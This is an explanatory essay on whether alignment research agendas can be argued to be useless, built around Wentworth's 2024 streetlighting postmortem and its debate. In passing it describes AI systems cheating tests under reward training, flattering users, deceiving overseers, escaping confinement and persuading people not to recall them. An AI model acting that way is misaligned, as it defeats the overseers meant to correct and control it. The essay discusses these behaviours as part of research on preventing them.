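# Can argument show that an alignment research agenda is useless, and why do researchers resist hearing it about their own work?

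## What it means to call a research agenda useless

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that their makers and users intend. In one familiar failure, which researchers call sycophancy, a chatbot asked for its opinion of a user's essay tends to praise it. *AI in 2025*, a review of the year from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, notes that models in controlled tests in 2023 already changed their answers to agree with whatever position a user stated. The bigger worry behind much of the field is that an AI far more capable than humans could pursue something its makers did not intend and do irreversible damage. Many researchers count human extinction among the possibilities.

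A research agenda is a line of work with a stated problem, a method and a reason to expect the results to help. Some people in the field believe that most of its agendas cannot help with the bigger worry, and that the people pursuing them avoid noticing this. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this charge in a 2024 postmortem of the field. Whether it is right depends partly on what "useless" means, because people use the word for largely unrelated complaints.

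### Two ways of working, and what they aim at

Prosaic alignment is the mostly experimental work of aligning AI built with current machine-learning methods. Inoculation prompting is an example. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, reports in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that a model learning to program by trial and reward sometimes finds a way to cheat the tests, and that the cheating can spread into serious misbehaviour elsewhere. To limit this spread, researchers tell the model during training that it should cheat, on the theory that cheating on request does less to teach it to be a cheat in general. They can try this on models they already have and measure the result.

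Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on what goals, reasoning and agency are, and its results are meant to hold for any AI. Wentworth's own agenda, natural abstractions, is part of this work. He suspects that useful concepts share a format, and that this format is a fairly objective fact about the mathematics of the world. Someone who had mastered the format could find a given concept inside an unfamiliar AI, and perhaps make that concept the AI's goal.

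Critics use "hard parts" to mean the problems that must be solved to align AI much smarter than humans and that most work avoids. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has given the best-known account of one. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that working out how to aim a very capable AI at anything looks harder to him than working out where to aim it. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) illustrates this with diamond. Diamond is a clearly defined target, carbon atoms in a tetrahedral lattice, yet Soares thinks nobody knows how to build a highly capable AI that would reliably keep making it. Training could produce a system that makes diamond-like things in the situations training covers. But he expects that at some point the system's abilities will start to work in many new situations at once, which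 he calls the sharp left turn, and that its alignment will not keep up. He cites evolution as a precedent, because humans were selected for leaving descendants but still invented birth control.

Hubinger lists different hard parts, including overseeing systems whose work people cannot judge and training on long tasks, such as running a company, where gathering money and influence helps whatever the final goal is. So the charge that an agenda avoids the hard parts always depends on whose list is used.

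A bottleneck is a problem that people must solve before they can reach the overall goal. Critics sometimes use the word more narrowly, for the problem that people must solve first. Stuart Armstrong's agenda was to extend an AI's grasp of good and bad behaviour from familiar cases to new ones, which he called necessary for alignment. In an exchange that Soares reprints, Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed that the field would need this eventually, but he thought the current bottleneck was understanding what goes on inside AI systems.

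A theory of impact, which many people call a theory of change, is the stated chain of steps by which a piece of research would reduce the risk from AI. Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research* has researchers name the change they ultimately want, such as lower existential risk from AI, and break the path to it into parts. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives such a theory for most of the agendas it covers. Its entry for iterative alignment, the routine tuning of a model's output, consists mostly of assumptions, including that progress is smooth and that a model will not easily manage deception without practice.

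Writing out the chain shows which step a critic can dispute. The agenda for inoculation prompting is weakest at a late step, where a method that works on models that cheat openly must keep working on models that hide their cheating. The natural abstractions agenda is weakest at the first step. Soares rejects its key hypothesis and does not expect the agenda to succeed, but he grants that success would solve a big part of the problem.

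### Five claims and five verdicts

A researcher can claim a great deal for an agenda or rather little. From the strongest claim to the weakest:

1. It would solve the alignment problem.
2. It removes a bottleneck.
3. It supplies one component of a solution that also needs others.
4. It is a step toward something better, even if nothing of the present method survives.
5. It trains people or informs policy, whatever becomes of the results.

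*What is it to solve the alignment problem* distinguishes solving the alignment problem from handling it, which can mean staying safe while giving up the main benefits of superintelligent AI, and from avoiding it by not building such AI at all. An agenda that fails to solve the problem may still work well for avoiding it.

Researchers often make the weaker claims openly. Hubinger endorses going as far as possible with present methods and then handing the hard parts to an AI that does alignment research, so present methods are a step in his plan. He adds that people must still work on the hard parts themselves, partly because the automated researcher also needs to be aligned. He values experiments on deliberately misaligned models partly because they produce evidence that could persuade the rest of the world to invest, which is a claim about policy.

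A critic who calls a research agenda useless can mean at least five things. The simplest is that its goal is impossible to reach with the agenda's method, and perhaps with any method.

A critic can also say that the goal is beside the point. Soares said this of a proposal, which he attributes to Owen Cotton-Barratt, to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Keeping a very capable AI truthful is one case of keeping it directed at anything, Soares replied, and truth is harder to pin down than diamond. On his view the proposal takes the unsolved problem as solved. (He wrote both sides of that dialogue himself and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans he discussed.)

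He had a higher opinion of the targets that Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy had chosen in agent foundations, but still found the work too slow. He expected it to take a century at the pace of the previous decade.

An agenda can be called useless because the work would happen anyway. This is a claim about its counterfactual value, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on iterative alignment, and most of the industry funds it. With that many people, companies would presumably get much of the same result without any one researcher, however good the result is. Adrià Garriga-Alonso reached a similar conclusion about his own field. He told the publication Transformer, for *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), that he had quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment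 work, since he thought current strategies would be enough.

Finally, a critic can call the work harmful. Soares thought that some newcomers end up making AI more powerful under "a thin veneer of alignment research". He feared something similar even for work he supports, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems.

| Verdict | Claims it defeats, if true | Claims it can leave standing |
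|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Solution; also bottleneck or component, where these need the full goal | Step; people and policy |
| Beside the point | Solution, bottleneck, component | Step; people and policy |
| Too slow | Solution, bottleneck, component | Step, if partial results come in time; people and policy |
| Would happen anyway | None, but the researcher's own contribution shrinks toward nothing | All five, as descriptions of the results |
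| Harmful | None, but the damage outweighs the benefit | All five, as descriptions of the benefit |

### How a refutation can miss

Suppose a group sets out to build a checker that can take the code of any AI system and determine, always correctly and in finite time, whether that system will ever delete a certain protected file. The group says this would solve alignment, since one could check for any forbidden act the same way.

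A critic can prove that no such checker exists. Given any program P and its input, the critic can build a system Q that runs P without giving it access to the file, then deletes the file if P finishes. Q deletes the file if and only if P finishes, so a checker that is right about Q also determines whether P finishes. Since P could be any program, the checker could determine this for all programs, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

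Turing's theorem refutes the claim that the agenda will solve the problem, but not the claim that it is a step toward something better. While working toward the impossible checker, the group might build a modest one that handles only programs of a restricted form and answers "don't know" about the rest, and this might lead to a useful tool. A critic who wants to rule that out needs another argument, for instance that real AI systems are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers and the modest checker would answer "don't know" about every one of them. That may well be true, but it does not follow from Turing's theorem, so the theorem alone does not show that the agenda is useless.

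The group is tempted too. Once the proof is out, it can say that it only ever meant the checker as a step. If it then writes down a new theory of impact, with a named tool at the end and a reason to think the modest checker leads there, it has learned something. If it carries on as before and changes only the first paragraph of the grant application, one starts to suspect motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence and arguments in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. A person can do this sincerely, because the bias lies in how hard they test each argument, and they may not notice it. Clamping, which means holding one belief fixed so that others must shift to fit it, goes further. Critics also have conclusions they want to reach, especially if they have agendas of their own.

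### Three kinds of argument

The case against the checker is a proof of impossibility. Anyone who accepts its premises can answer it only by finding an error in the proof or by showing that the agenda needs only something weaker than what the theorem proves impossible. None of Soares's objections is an impossibility proof.

Soares mostly names obstacles that have no known way round them. For example, he named two obstacles to the plan to train a second system to report what a first system knows, so that people can catch deception early. The first system might gain new abilities from somewhere other than training, as humans gained theirs from culture, and further training might then not correct it quickly enough. Its concepts might also suddenly become unreadable to the second system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued in the same way against a proposal by Paul Christiano, another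 alignment researcher. He wrote in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that he could see no "concrete setup" in which all the proposal's parts worked at once.

An argument like that rests on the fact that no one has yet found a way around the obstacle. It is stronger the longer capable people have looked, and a single good idea can defeat it. Researchers can also reply that the obstacle will never arise, as many do about the sharp left turn. Soares finds this reply unsatisfying because, he says, it disputes that the problem exists when he had asked for a solution.

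The third kind of argument is a judgement that the work aims at the wrong thing. Armstrong's group was training image classifiers to ask for guidance when a picture was ambiguous. Bensinger said that this had little to do with making a far more capable AI safe, and compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. He did not predict that the training would fail, so good results with classifiers cannot answer him. A reason to think the two problems share a structure would, but people's views on that tend to depend on where they think the danger lies, which makes this kind of judgement easier to reach than the other two but harder to settle.

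### Why nobody can simply check

In most engineering, a claim that work is useless can eventually be tested, for example by seeing whether a bridge stands. But alignment researchers want their work to hold for systems that do not exist yet. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) starts from this difficulty and asks how today's research can affect the safety of future systems when the future is distant and uncertain.

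Waiting for the systems to arrive may not help as much as hoped. Hubinger points out that when people can read a record of what an AI did and see whether it was bad, they have ground truth and can correct the fault and try again. With a system smarter than its overseers, that check fails because the faults may be too subtle for them to catch. In November 2025 he judged that people could still check models this way. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer in 2026 that the field was still working "on easy mode".

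Researchers have a partial substitute in model organisms, which are models they deliberately give a flaw so that they can test whether a method finds or removes it. The results then have to carry over to flaws that nobody planted, and a critic who thinks the work aims at the wrong thing will dispute that they do. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* takes the extreme position that experience with present language models provides almost no evidence about how to align an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with human-level ability or better across the board. Its reason is that the algorithms inside those models need not resemble an AGI's thinking.

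That seems too strong, because some forecasts have been tested against evidence. In early 2024 Hubinger gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that enlarging models trained only to predict text would by itself lead to catastrophic misalignment. Companies kept enlarging them, the problem did not appear, and by late 2025 he had cut his estimate to between 1 and 5 percent. He did not similarly lower his estimate of 20 to 25 percent for training on long real-world tasks, because there had been so little of that training.

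People therefore change their views by very different amounts in response to the same uneventful record. Garriga-Alonso takes it as good news about the whole problem, concluding that developers can fail many times, learn from each failure and still be all right. Soares encountered an earlier form of this reasoning in 2022, when people promised to change their minds if language models turned out to be strangely hard to train on ethical questions. He answered that his view had never predicted such trouble, and that he did not expect much more advance evidence than the field already had.

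## The 2024 dispute over whether most alignment research avoids the real problem

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* appeared on 26 December 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field argues in public, and drew 176 comments. It begins with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth uses "streetlighting" to mean working on a problem because it is easy to make progress on rather than because solving it would help. He thinks the large majority of AI safety researchers do this. He had hoped for years that the field would agree on its central problems and then move faster, but by the end of 2024 he had basically given up that hope.

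He does not argue for the premise. He expects most people in the field to have some account of why their own work is an exception, and answering them all would take hundreds of pages that nobody will write. Instead, he links to his own series of posts, "Why Not Just…", and to Soares's post on plans that miss the hard parts. He also apologises to the researchers he is about to psychoanalyse and tells them they are not the audience.

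In one post in the series, Wentworth compares handing alignment research over to an AI with hiring a specialist in a field one does not understand. The customer cannot tell good work from work that only looks good, and will often pay for the second. People who do not understand alignment would have the same problem judging an AI's research, so the plan requires some of the understanding it was supposed to supply. Soares's expectation of a sharp left turn is the argument in his post that bears most directly on present work. If he is right, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence of how later models will behave.

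A defender of delegation can reply that checking research is often easier than doing it, and many people doubt the sharp left turn will happen. A reader who accepts both points will think much of the postmortem explains a mistake nobody is making.

### Selection without self-deception

Wentworth's main explanation works even if everyone is rational. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, with similar training. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the humans' own instruments would mislead them. Bob spends those months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge see who is right. Alice comes to understand why ELK is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob has some small results and feels that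 he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying. His results are easy to see, even though it is hard to measure what either researcher did for human survival.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 people enter the field together, half working on hard problems and half on easy ones. Each year, 30 percent of those on hard problems and 80 percent of those on easy ones stay in the field, and nobody switches between the two.

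| Years after starting | On hard problems | On easy problems | Share on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 15 | 40 | 27% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 32 | 12% |
| 3 | 1.35 | 25.6 | 5% |

After three years, about one in twenty of the remaining researchers works on a hard problem, even though no one has deceived themselves. Only the ratio of the two retention rates matters, because each year the ratio of hard-problem to easy-problem researchers is multiplied by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. If funders were more patient and kept 60 percent of the people on hard problems each year, about 30 percent of the remaining researchers would be working on hard problems after three years.

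The whole field would be less lopsided than its veterans. With 100 newcomers every year, split evenly as before, the share working on hard problems would settle at about 22 percent, because so many researchers would have just arrived. But veterans choose the projects and train the newcomers, so the share among veterans probably matters more.

Wentworth thinks that AI companies select among ideas in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive called Sam, who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. Sam consults two thinkers called Eliezer and Paul, evidently named after Yudkowsky and Christiano. Eliezer thinks alignment is very difficult and racing is out of the question. Paul's view can be read loosely as allowing that racing might sometimes be good, so Sam adopts a version of it that favors racing even more than Paul does. Sam may be entirely sincere about safety, but the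 company still ends up with whichever view lets it keep racing.

As Wentworth himself says, none of this shows that the easy problems are the wrong ones. Many people would work on easy problems whether or not those problems were worth solving, so the number of people working on them isn't evidence either way.

### Carol's flinch

Selection works by removing people, so it cannot explain why newcomers would drift toward easy problems before anyone has had time to leave. Wentworth believes they do, and his explanation is the flinch. His example is Carol, who also starts on ELK. She notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors through which humans observe what it does. In an extreme case nobody could detect that anything was wrong, so researchers could not find and fix faults, and training would reward the AI for good readings instead of good results. Carol briefly wonders whether one could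 do without accurate sensors, and Wentworth says that at that moment she is thinking about the real problem for the first time. She sees no way to begin, and within seconds she turns back to something easier.

The reasons come afterwards. Wentworth lists four common ones:

1. Carol adds an assumption that makes the problem simpler, and claims that the problem is impossible without it.
2. She says that she is not trying to solve the whole problem, but that the easier version should be useful progress.
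3. She says that her work is for near-term AI systems, which will hopefully solve the harder problems themselves.
4. She does not think about whether the easier problem leads anywhere. The people around her act as if her work is useful, and that is enough. Wentworth considers this the most common case.

He thinks it hardly matters which of these reasons she gives, because if someone argues her out of one, she will soon find another. The only solution, in his view, is to stop the flinch.

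As evidence that people behave this way, he mentions a workshop where participants tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You in a single attempt. They apparently kept adding an assumption and insisting that the level was impossible without it. This illustrates the first rationalization well. But a puzzle game has a known solution, so it is easy to tell afterwards that the assumption was false, and nobody can do that yet for the assumptions in alignment research.

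A larger difficulty is that people who never flinched say the same things. Hubinger's plan to hand the hard parts to an automated researcher sounds much like Carol's third reason, but he argues for it and names what could go wrong. Someone who hears only "later AIs will help with that" cannot tell whether the speaker flinched or reasoned their way to it. They would have to know what the speaker does when a premise of the plan turns out to be false.

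The two models also call for different remedies. Funders could counter selection by supporting people through years without results. Wentworth's remedy for the flinch is to find people who look at a hard problem and see somewhere to start, as physicists often do in his experience. He says they need to be at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He blames the field's weakness largely on recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He says the clubs' members are mostly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates.

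A commenter disputed that claim with figures from MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers. Only about 20 percent of its participants over the previous four or so rounds had been undergraduates, and in the latest round student groups ranked sixth among the sources of applicants, behind sources such as personal recommendations and posts on X. These figures count against Wentworth's account of where the field's researchers come from, though MATS is only one programme and some of its participants may have first heard of alignment in a student club years earlier. Another commenter doubted that the hard parts call for a physicist's abilities, and thought that a willingness to stay confused for years mattered more. Wentworth replied that he had mainly meant a physicist's wide knowledge of applied mathematics, since people usually find a starting point by borrowing a tool from a problem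 that looks similar.

### If the arguments are good, they should persuade

The most direct objection came from a commenter who doubted that researchers flinch from hard problems. He wrote that pointing out a new difficulty, such as sensor tampering, earns a researcher respect in this field, so he saw no reason for anyone to turn away from one. He thought that about 90 percent of the alignment researchers he knew were doing work that looked good for the main problem, and he approved of the work at Redwood Research, METR and ARC. In his view, these people were smart and cared about the outcome, so if their work would obviously not help even if it succeeded, they would want to know and would have worked it out.

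The commenter then argued that if Wentworth was right, he should be able to convince the commenter's friends that various agendas they liked were doomed. The commenter was fairly sure that Wentworth could not.

When others pointed to the flinch, the commenter conceded that Wentworth's account could explain why people will not accept that *their own* work is useless. But he said it would be surprising if they also flinched from valid arguments about every other category of useless work.

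Suppose the field has five agendas of equal size, and there is a valid argument against each. Every researcher is attached to one agenda and has no stake in the other four. If researchers resist only the arguments against their own work, and have heard the arguments against the other four agendas, then four fifths of the field should think each agenda useless. An interpretability researcher, for example, has no obvious reason to protect the debate agenda. Yet the commenter's friends seemed to think well of one another's agendas.

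Anyone who wants to keep Wentworth's position therefore has to explain why the other four fifths are unmoved. One reply in the thread was that flinching from one topic also distorts how people see others. A more ordinary explanation is that most people have never worked through the arguments. Wentworth himself says that a full case would run to hundreds of pages, and the commenter's reasoning depends on the word "obviously". People could easily fail to notice that their work is useless if it takes a long argument to show it. But in that case they may simply not have finished the argument, and we don't need to suppose that they flinched.

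The argument also has to account for researchers who have left, because the selection model applies to opinions too. Alice, for example, left after becoming convinced that she was getting nowhere on ELK. If a good argument against an agenda persuades half the people working on it and that half leaves, a critic who talks only to those who remain will find nobody who was persuaded and conclude that argument doesn't change researchers' minds.

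Several people spoke from experience about whether researchers flinch from the hard problems. One said that researchers had been more honest about it five years earlier, when they would say almost openly that the real problems were too hard, that they had to eat and have friends, and that they would look for funding for something vaguely related to safety. Another, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years, said the vast majority did comfortable, tractable work.

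These reports support the claim that people choose easy problems, but they are weaker evidence that people flinch from hard ones. Someone who says the real problem is too hard has considered it and decided not to work on it, perhaps wrongly, whereas Carol turns away before she has any reason to. A count of what 200 people work on also doesn't show why they chose it.

One commenter shared Wentworth's worries and thought much prosaic work doomed, but he blamed the critics for failing to persuade researchers. He said they repeated the same general concern, often apparently without having read the research. In his experience, when a critic reads the paper, listens to the researcher and then describes the situations in which the work would fail, the researcher is often receptive and sometimes changes direction. He gave no numbers, and politeness probably makes researchers seem more persuaded in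 person than they are. But if he is even half right, some of what looks like flinching is a reaction to being dismissed by someone who has not read the paper.

### Gao's comparison with the study of language

Leo Gao, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that most prosaic alignment work is basically streetlighting. But he objected to concluding from this that the whole field has gone astray. He called that inference a nirvana fallacy, which means rejecting something real because it falls short of an ideal.

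Gao compared alignment research with research on making AI more capable. Many older researchers in language and vision, he said, used to insist that neural networks were missing the essence of their subject. They argued that the networks learned syntax but not semantics, or had no model of the world, so larger networks brought nobody closer to real intelligence. Gao thought this view was reasonable, because networks were shallow in many ways, and he thought they still were. In his view, the mistake was to infer that there had been no progress because no network yet did everything a human can. Work that makes progress on a hard problem often does not seem, at the time, to address it.

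He added that most capabilities research is useless too. He estimated that at least 90 percent of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, contribute nothing toward AGI, yet the field has moved alarmingly fast. So the bad work in a field, and the incentives that produce it, don't rule out good work in the same field.

Wentworth replied that he accepted that 90 percent of anything is bad, but that in alignment the bad work also attracts the most attention and imitators. He answered the point about indirect progress by saying that one can often see fairly clearly that a piece of work does not lead to the hard parts by any route. Solving the rest of the alignment problem will change many things that nobody can now predict, so he proposed asking whether the work is general enough to remain relevant after those changes.

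Gao answered the first point by saying that popularity had been a poor guide to what mattered in capabilities research too. For a long time, researchers looked down on simply making models larger. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone noticed the 2020 paper on how performance improves with scale. This seems to answer Wentworth's reply, because it shows a field in which the fashionable work was mostly unimportant and the important work got done anyway.

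The comparison is also weaker because researchers who were wrong about scaling would eventually see their mistake. Once someone had trained a larger language model, anyone could see that it wrote better than the last one. Alignment researchers have no comparable test for systems that nobody has built, so good work could go unrecognised among the bad for much longer. Even in capabilities, not everyone was persuaded. Another commenter doubted Gao's claim that the sceptics had changed their minds, and pointed to a new paper that still argued against mistaking the behaviour of language models for an understanding of language.

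Gao and Wentworth then discussed particular agendas, which was rare in the thread. Their views on interpretability were close. Gao thought it might become the approach that works or might be a dead end, and compared it to how GPT-2 looked in its day. Wentworth said that most of the work was bad but that the field's incentives were tolerable. He thought the field was too slow, but that it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as the world seems to have.

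Gao named four more lines of work he thought plausibly good:

- model organisms;
- the study of why neural networks generalise as they do;
- reward models that stay accurate when another system tries hard to exploit them;
- scalable oversight, which covers debate and other ways of supervising AI systems whose work is hard to judge.

Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning AI significantly smarter than humans, even as a way of getting alignment research out of an AI. He made an exception for singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn, and allowed that frightening demonstrations have some value as political propaganda. One commenter did not see how oversight could be useless, since anyone who delegates research to an AI will need some way of overseeing it. Others asked him to spell out his reasons. The discussion had reached the arguments that the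 postmortem set aside, but Wentworth mostly stated his conclusions without arguing for them.

### When the easy problem is the right one

Several people defended choosing easier problems. They argued that researchers should consider both how important a problem is and how likely they are to make progress on it. If a hard problem is worth 100 units and a researcher has a 1 in 200 chance of solving it, its expected value is 0.5. An easier problem worth 2 units, with an even chance of success, has an expected value of 1. The researcher should therefore choose the easier problem, and this choice doesn't come from shying away from difficulty.

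Wentworth could accept the arithmetic but would dispute the 2. If the easier problem contributes nothing to aligning superhuman AI, its value for that purpose is zero, however likely the researcher is to solve it. The disagreement is therefore about how much partial progress is worth, which the postmortem takes as given.

One commenter argued that nobody knows the hard parts well enough to be so strict. Theorists disagree about what they are, and Christiano once listed 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky, so most people must be wrong about the problem in some important way. A researcher who refuses to be distracted from the hard parts may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a hopeless approach. The commenter guessed that this had historically done about as much damage as streetlighting, and he asked readers to consider how many of the leading researchers' agendas from 2018 had made little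 progress since.

Another commenter objected that Wentworth, in the story of Alice and Bob, treats it as settled that Alice was right to give up and that Bob's work on debate achieved nothing. The commenter wrote that theorems can rule out some classes of solution, but that no such theorem exists for ELK or debate. He argued that the known objections concern the worst case, and that a patchwork of imperfect methods might still overcome them. He said he would drop both directions if he thought the objections ruled out such a patchwork.

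Others made the same charge against theoretical work. One of them called theoretical work on the hard parts the real castle in the clouds. He said it rested on loose analogies with evolution and on assumptions such as unlimited computing power, and that the community's worst intellectual failure was waiting so long to experiment on real models. A defender of the theorists replied that machine learning relies on the same kind of idealisation. The standard proof that a neural network can approximate any function also ignores limits on computing power. He also asked what predictions the experimental side could offer about superintelligent systems. The answers did not impress him, because they did not concern whether such a system would seize resources or resist control.

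A more conciliatory reply was that prosaic work is valuable, but one more researcher would probably make a larger difference in theoretical work because far fewer people do it. This argument supports putting more people on the hard parts, which is a good part of what Wentworth wants, and it doesn't require calling anyone's work useless.

### Psychology from the armchair

Much of the irritation was about the post's method. One reader called the post "armchair psychologizing" about the cognitive deficits that keep the author's opponents from agreeing with him, and said this was his least favourite kind of post on the site. He also said that recruiting smarter people was not an interesting solution.

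Historians often explain why people made an error, and this is reasonable once someone has established that it was an error. It becomes a problem when the explanation replaces the argument that there was one. If every defence Carol offers counts as a rationalization, she has no way to show her critic that he is wrong. To his credit, Wentworth is open about having assumed the conclusion. But his vivid picture of Carol may still make readers more certain that her research is useless, even though they have learned nothing about it.

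Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel made the point with a parody. He had helped to organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praises as a place where people make progress on the hard parts, so he was not an obvious opponent. His comment retells the story of Sam with a physicist turned alignment researcher named John, which is Wentworth's first name. John has to write a postmortem, perhaps to cover for his own programme's lack of empirical grounding, or perhaps because he is sincerely concerned but bad at seeing his own faults. He chooses provocative dismissal over careful engagement because dismissal doesn't require him to understand what other researchers are doing.

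The parody works because its psychological claims are about as well supported as the original's. People can attribute convenient motives to nearly anyone, including the critic. The parody is not evidence against Wentworth's view of the field.

Gietelink Oldenziel also wrote a serious reply. He shares some of the concerns and thinks mathematical work on alignment is neglected and possibly crucial, but he found the blanket dismissal unfair and uninformed. It also antagonises people the theorists need. He quoted the researcher Adam Shai, who thinks anyone who disagrees with the mainstream has to show that they are right or do the work better. Shai thinks turning an idea into an experiment helps persuade others and is also one of the main ways a researcher can find out that the idea was wrong.

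Vanessa Kosoy, who works on agent foundations, liked the post despite some misgivings about its tone. She thought it left out the role of MIRI, which had promoted agent foundations and then more or less declared defeat. Many people concluded that any approach of that kind was doomed. If she is right, some researchers avoid the hard parts because they believed the best-known specialists, who said the attempt had failed.

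### The verdicts a year later

LessWrong reviews each year's posts after a delay, so readers can judge which ones have lasted. According to *Voting results for the 2024 review*, members nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts written in 2024, and 94 people wrote reviews. Reviewers were split on Wentworth's post.

One reviewer gave Wentworth's post −4 points and judged it harmful on balance. He thought it got checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of MATS participants, and that the posts it linked to did not sufficiently explain why Wentworth held his view. Most of it read to him as someone who likes the style of physics complaining that the average alignment researcher has different tastes. He did agree that people at AI companies have real incentives to believe that alignment is easy. He had argued when the post came out that much so-called streetlighting is sensible prioritisation,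 and a year later he basically still thought so.

Another reviewer had paid the post little attention when it came out. On rereading it, he found much of it insightful, including the account of streetlighting, the flinch and the criticism of recruitment, and he gave it +4. He didn't give it +9 because he thought the whole argument assumed that good research starts from the problem and works backwards. He thinks that people with well-developed curiosity and taste can do great alignment work without trying to solve "the problem", and that the field would do better to aim for deep scientific understanding. On that view, Carol may have been right to turn to something else, even if she did it by reflex.

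## Motivated perception: how guarding one belief can hide other flaws

The 2024 thread left open why most of the field doesn't accept the arguments against other people's work, when researchers aren't protecting their own. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on theories of agency, suggested that flinches warp a person's perceptions and that the warping generalises. Someone who protects one plan from criticism may then miss the flaws in other plans, including plans they never cared about.

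This is a claim about motivated perception, in which a person's wishes change what they notice or can understand before they weigh any arguments. Motivated reasoning is milder because the researcher still takes in the argument against her agenda. A better argument may still change her mind, which it couldn't do if she never took it in.

### How one guarded belief spreads

Benson-Tilsen's toy example concerns confinement, or boxing, which means keeping a powerful AI inside a sealed system so that it can do no harm. Someone attached to this plan first says that the AI could not break out, trick its keepers or learn about the outside world. A critic persuades them that it could, because an AI might improve itself and become far better than any human at hacking, protein folding and persuasion. To keep their faith in confinement, the person then stops believing that an AI could become so capable.

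Later a colleague suggests releasing AI systems in stages and recalling any that behave badly. A vastly superhuman AI could defeat this plan too, for instance by persuading people not to recall it. The person has no stake in the plan, but they see nothing wrong with it because they no longer believe in such an AI.

Some invented probabilities show how large the effect can be. Let C be the statement that AI can become vastly superhuman, and suppose a fair-minded person gives it a probability of 0.6. Confinement works with probability 0.05 if C is true and 0.8 if C is false. Its overall chance of working is

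0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.03 + 0.32 = 0.35.

Someone who treats it as certain that confinement works ignores all the cases in which it fails. The remaining cases have a total probability of 0.35, and those where C is true account for only 0.03 of that, so this person's probability for C falls to 0.03/0.35, or about 0.09.

Now suppose staged release is safe with probability 0.1 if C is true and 0.9 if it is false. The fair-minded person puts its safety at

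0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42.

The person who has clamped their belief in confinement gets

0.09 × 0.1 + 0.91 × 0.9 ≈ 0.83.

The plan looks about twice as safe, although nobody has learned anything about it. The calculation assumes the two plans are connected only through C. Benson-Tilsen describes the person as clamping C directly to "no", which would raise the figure to 0.9.

Such a person may not seem stubborn. Suppose both people see evidence that is ten times as likely if C is true as if it is false. The fair-minded person's probability for C goes from 0.6 to 0.94, and they now think staged release has only a 15 percent chance of being safe. The other person's goes from 0.09 to 0.48. That is a larger change, and a critic might be pleased with the conversation, but the other person still thinks staged release is slightly more likely to be safe than not.

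Guarding C can hide only flaws that depend on C. If staged release would fail because a company won't recall a profitable product, someone guarding a belief in confinement should see that flaw as clearly as anyone, because the belief has no bearing on it. So Benson-Tilsen's model solves the puzzle only to the extent that different agendas fail for the same few reasons. If five agendas each have a different flaw, guarding one agenda doesn't hide the flaws in the other four.

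Benson-Tilsen thinks the reasons are shared, and he gave two examples that he considers more realistic. In one, he tells people who favour structures for decision making, such as constitutions, that these structures are not reflectively stable. A goal or rule is reflectively stable if an agent that can examine and change itself would choose to keep it. An AI might follow its constitution today and drop it once it can rewrite its own way of deciding. According to Benson-Tilsen, someone attached to constitutions then fails to understand reflective stability in general, and so can't see why two other methods would fail. One of these adds a chosen pattern to a network's internal activity to steer what it does, and the other removes the parts that produce unwanted thoughts.

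His other example, which he calls perhaps more controversial, is a longer list that includes detecting deception, monitoring an AI's written reasoning, and basically anything that uses training by reward. He thinks all of these fail because creative thought begins with something illegible that accompanies the legible reasoning. A monitor that reads only the legible part would miss where the new ideas come from.

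These premises are disputed. Many people who understand reflective stability think that training can make a constitution stable enough, or that other safeguards can make up for its weakness. They would understand Benson-Tilsen's conclusion and still reject it. To tell whether someone disagrees with the objection or fails to see it, a critic could ask them to restate it until the critic is satisfied. If they can do that and still disagree, they haven't failed to see the objection. Benson-Tilsen doesn't mention having tried this.

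### "My research is high value"

Wentworth replied with an amendment, saying that in his many conversations with researchers, they have usually held fixed the belief that "my research is high value" but could give up the belief that it will solve alignment. When he explains why someone's direction is utterly insufficient, they usually don't deny the problem. They tell him that the work is still valuable even though it doesn't address a bottleneck, or that it may be part of a bigger solution or a step toward something better.

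A second invented example shows why holding this belief fixed would push people into these fallback claims. Suppose a piece of research can be valuable in three ways, by removing a bottleneck, supplying a component or being a useful step. Each has an independent 20 percent chance of applying, so the chance that at least one applies is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Now suppose a critic rules them out one at a time.

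| What the critic has ruled out | Chance that the work is valuable, to an open mind | Chance that it is a useful step, to an open mind | Chance that it is a useful step, if its value is held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 20% | 41% |
| Bottleneck | 36% | 20% | 56% |
| Bottleneck and component | 20% | 20% | 100% |

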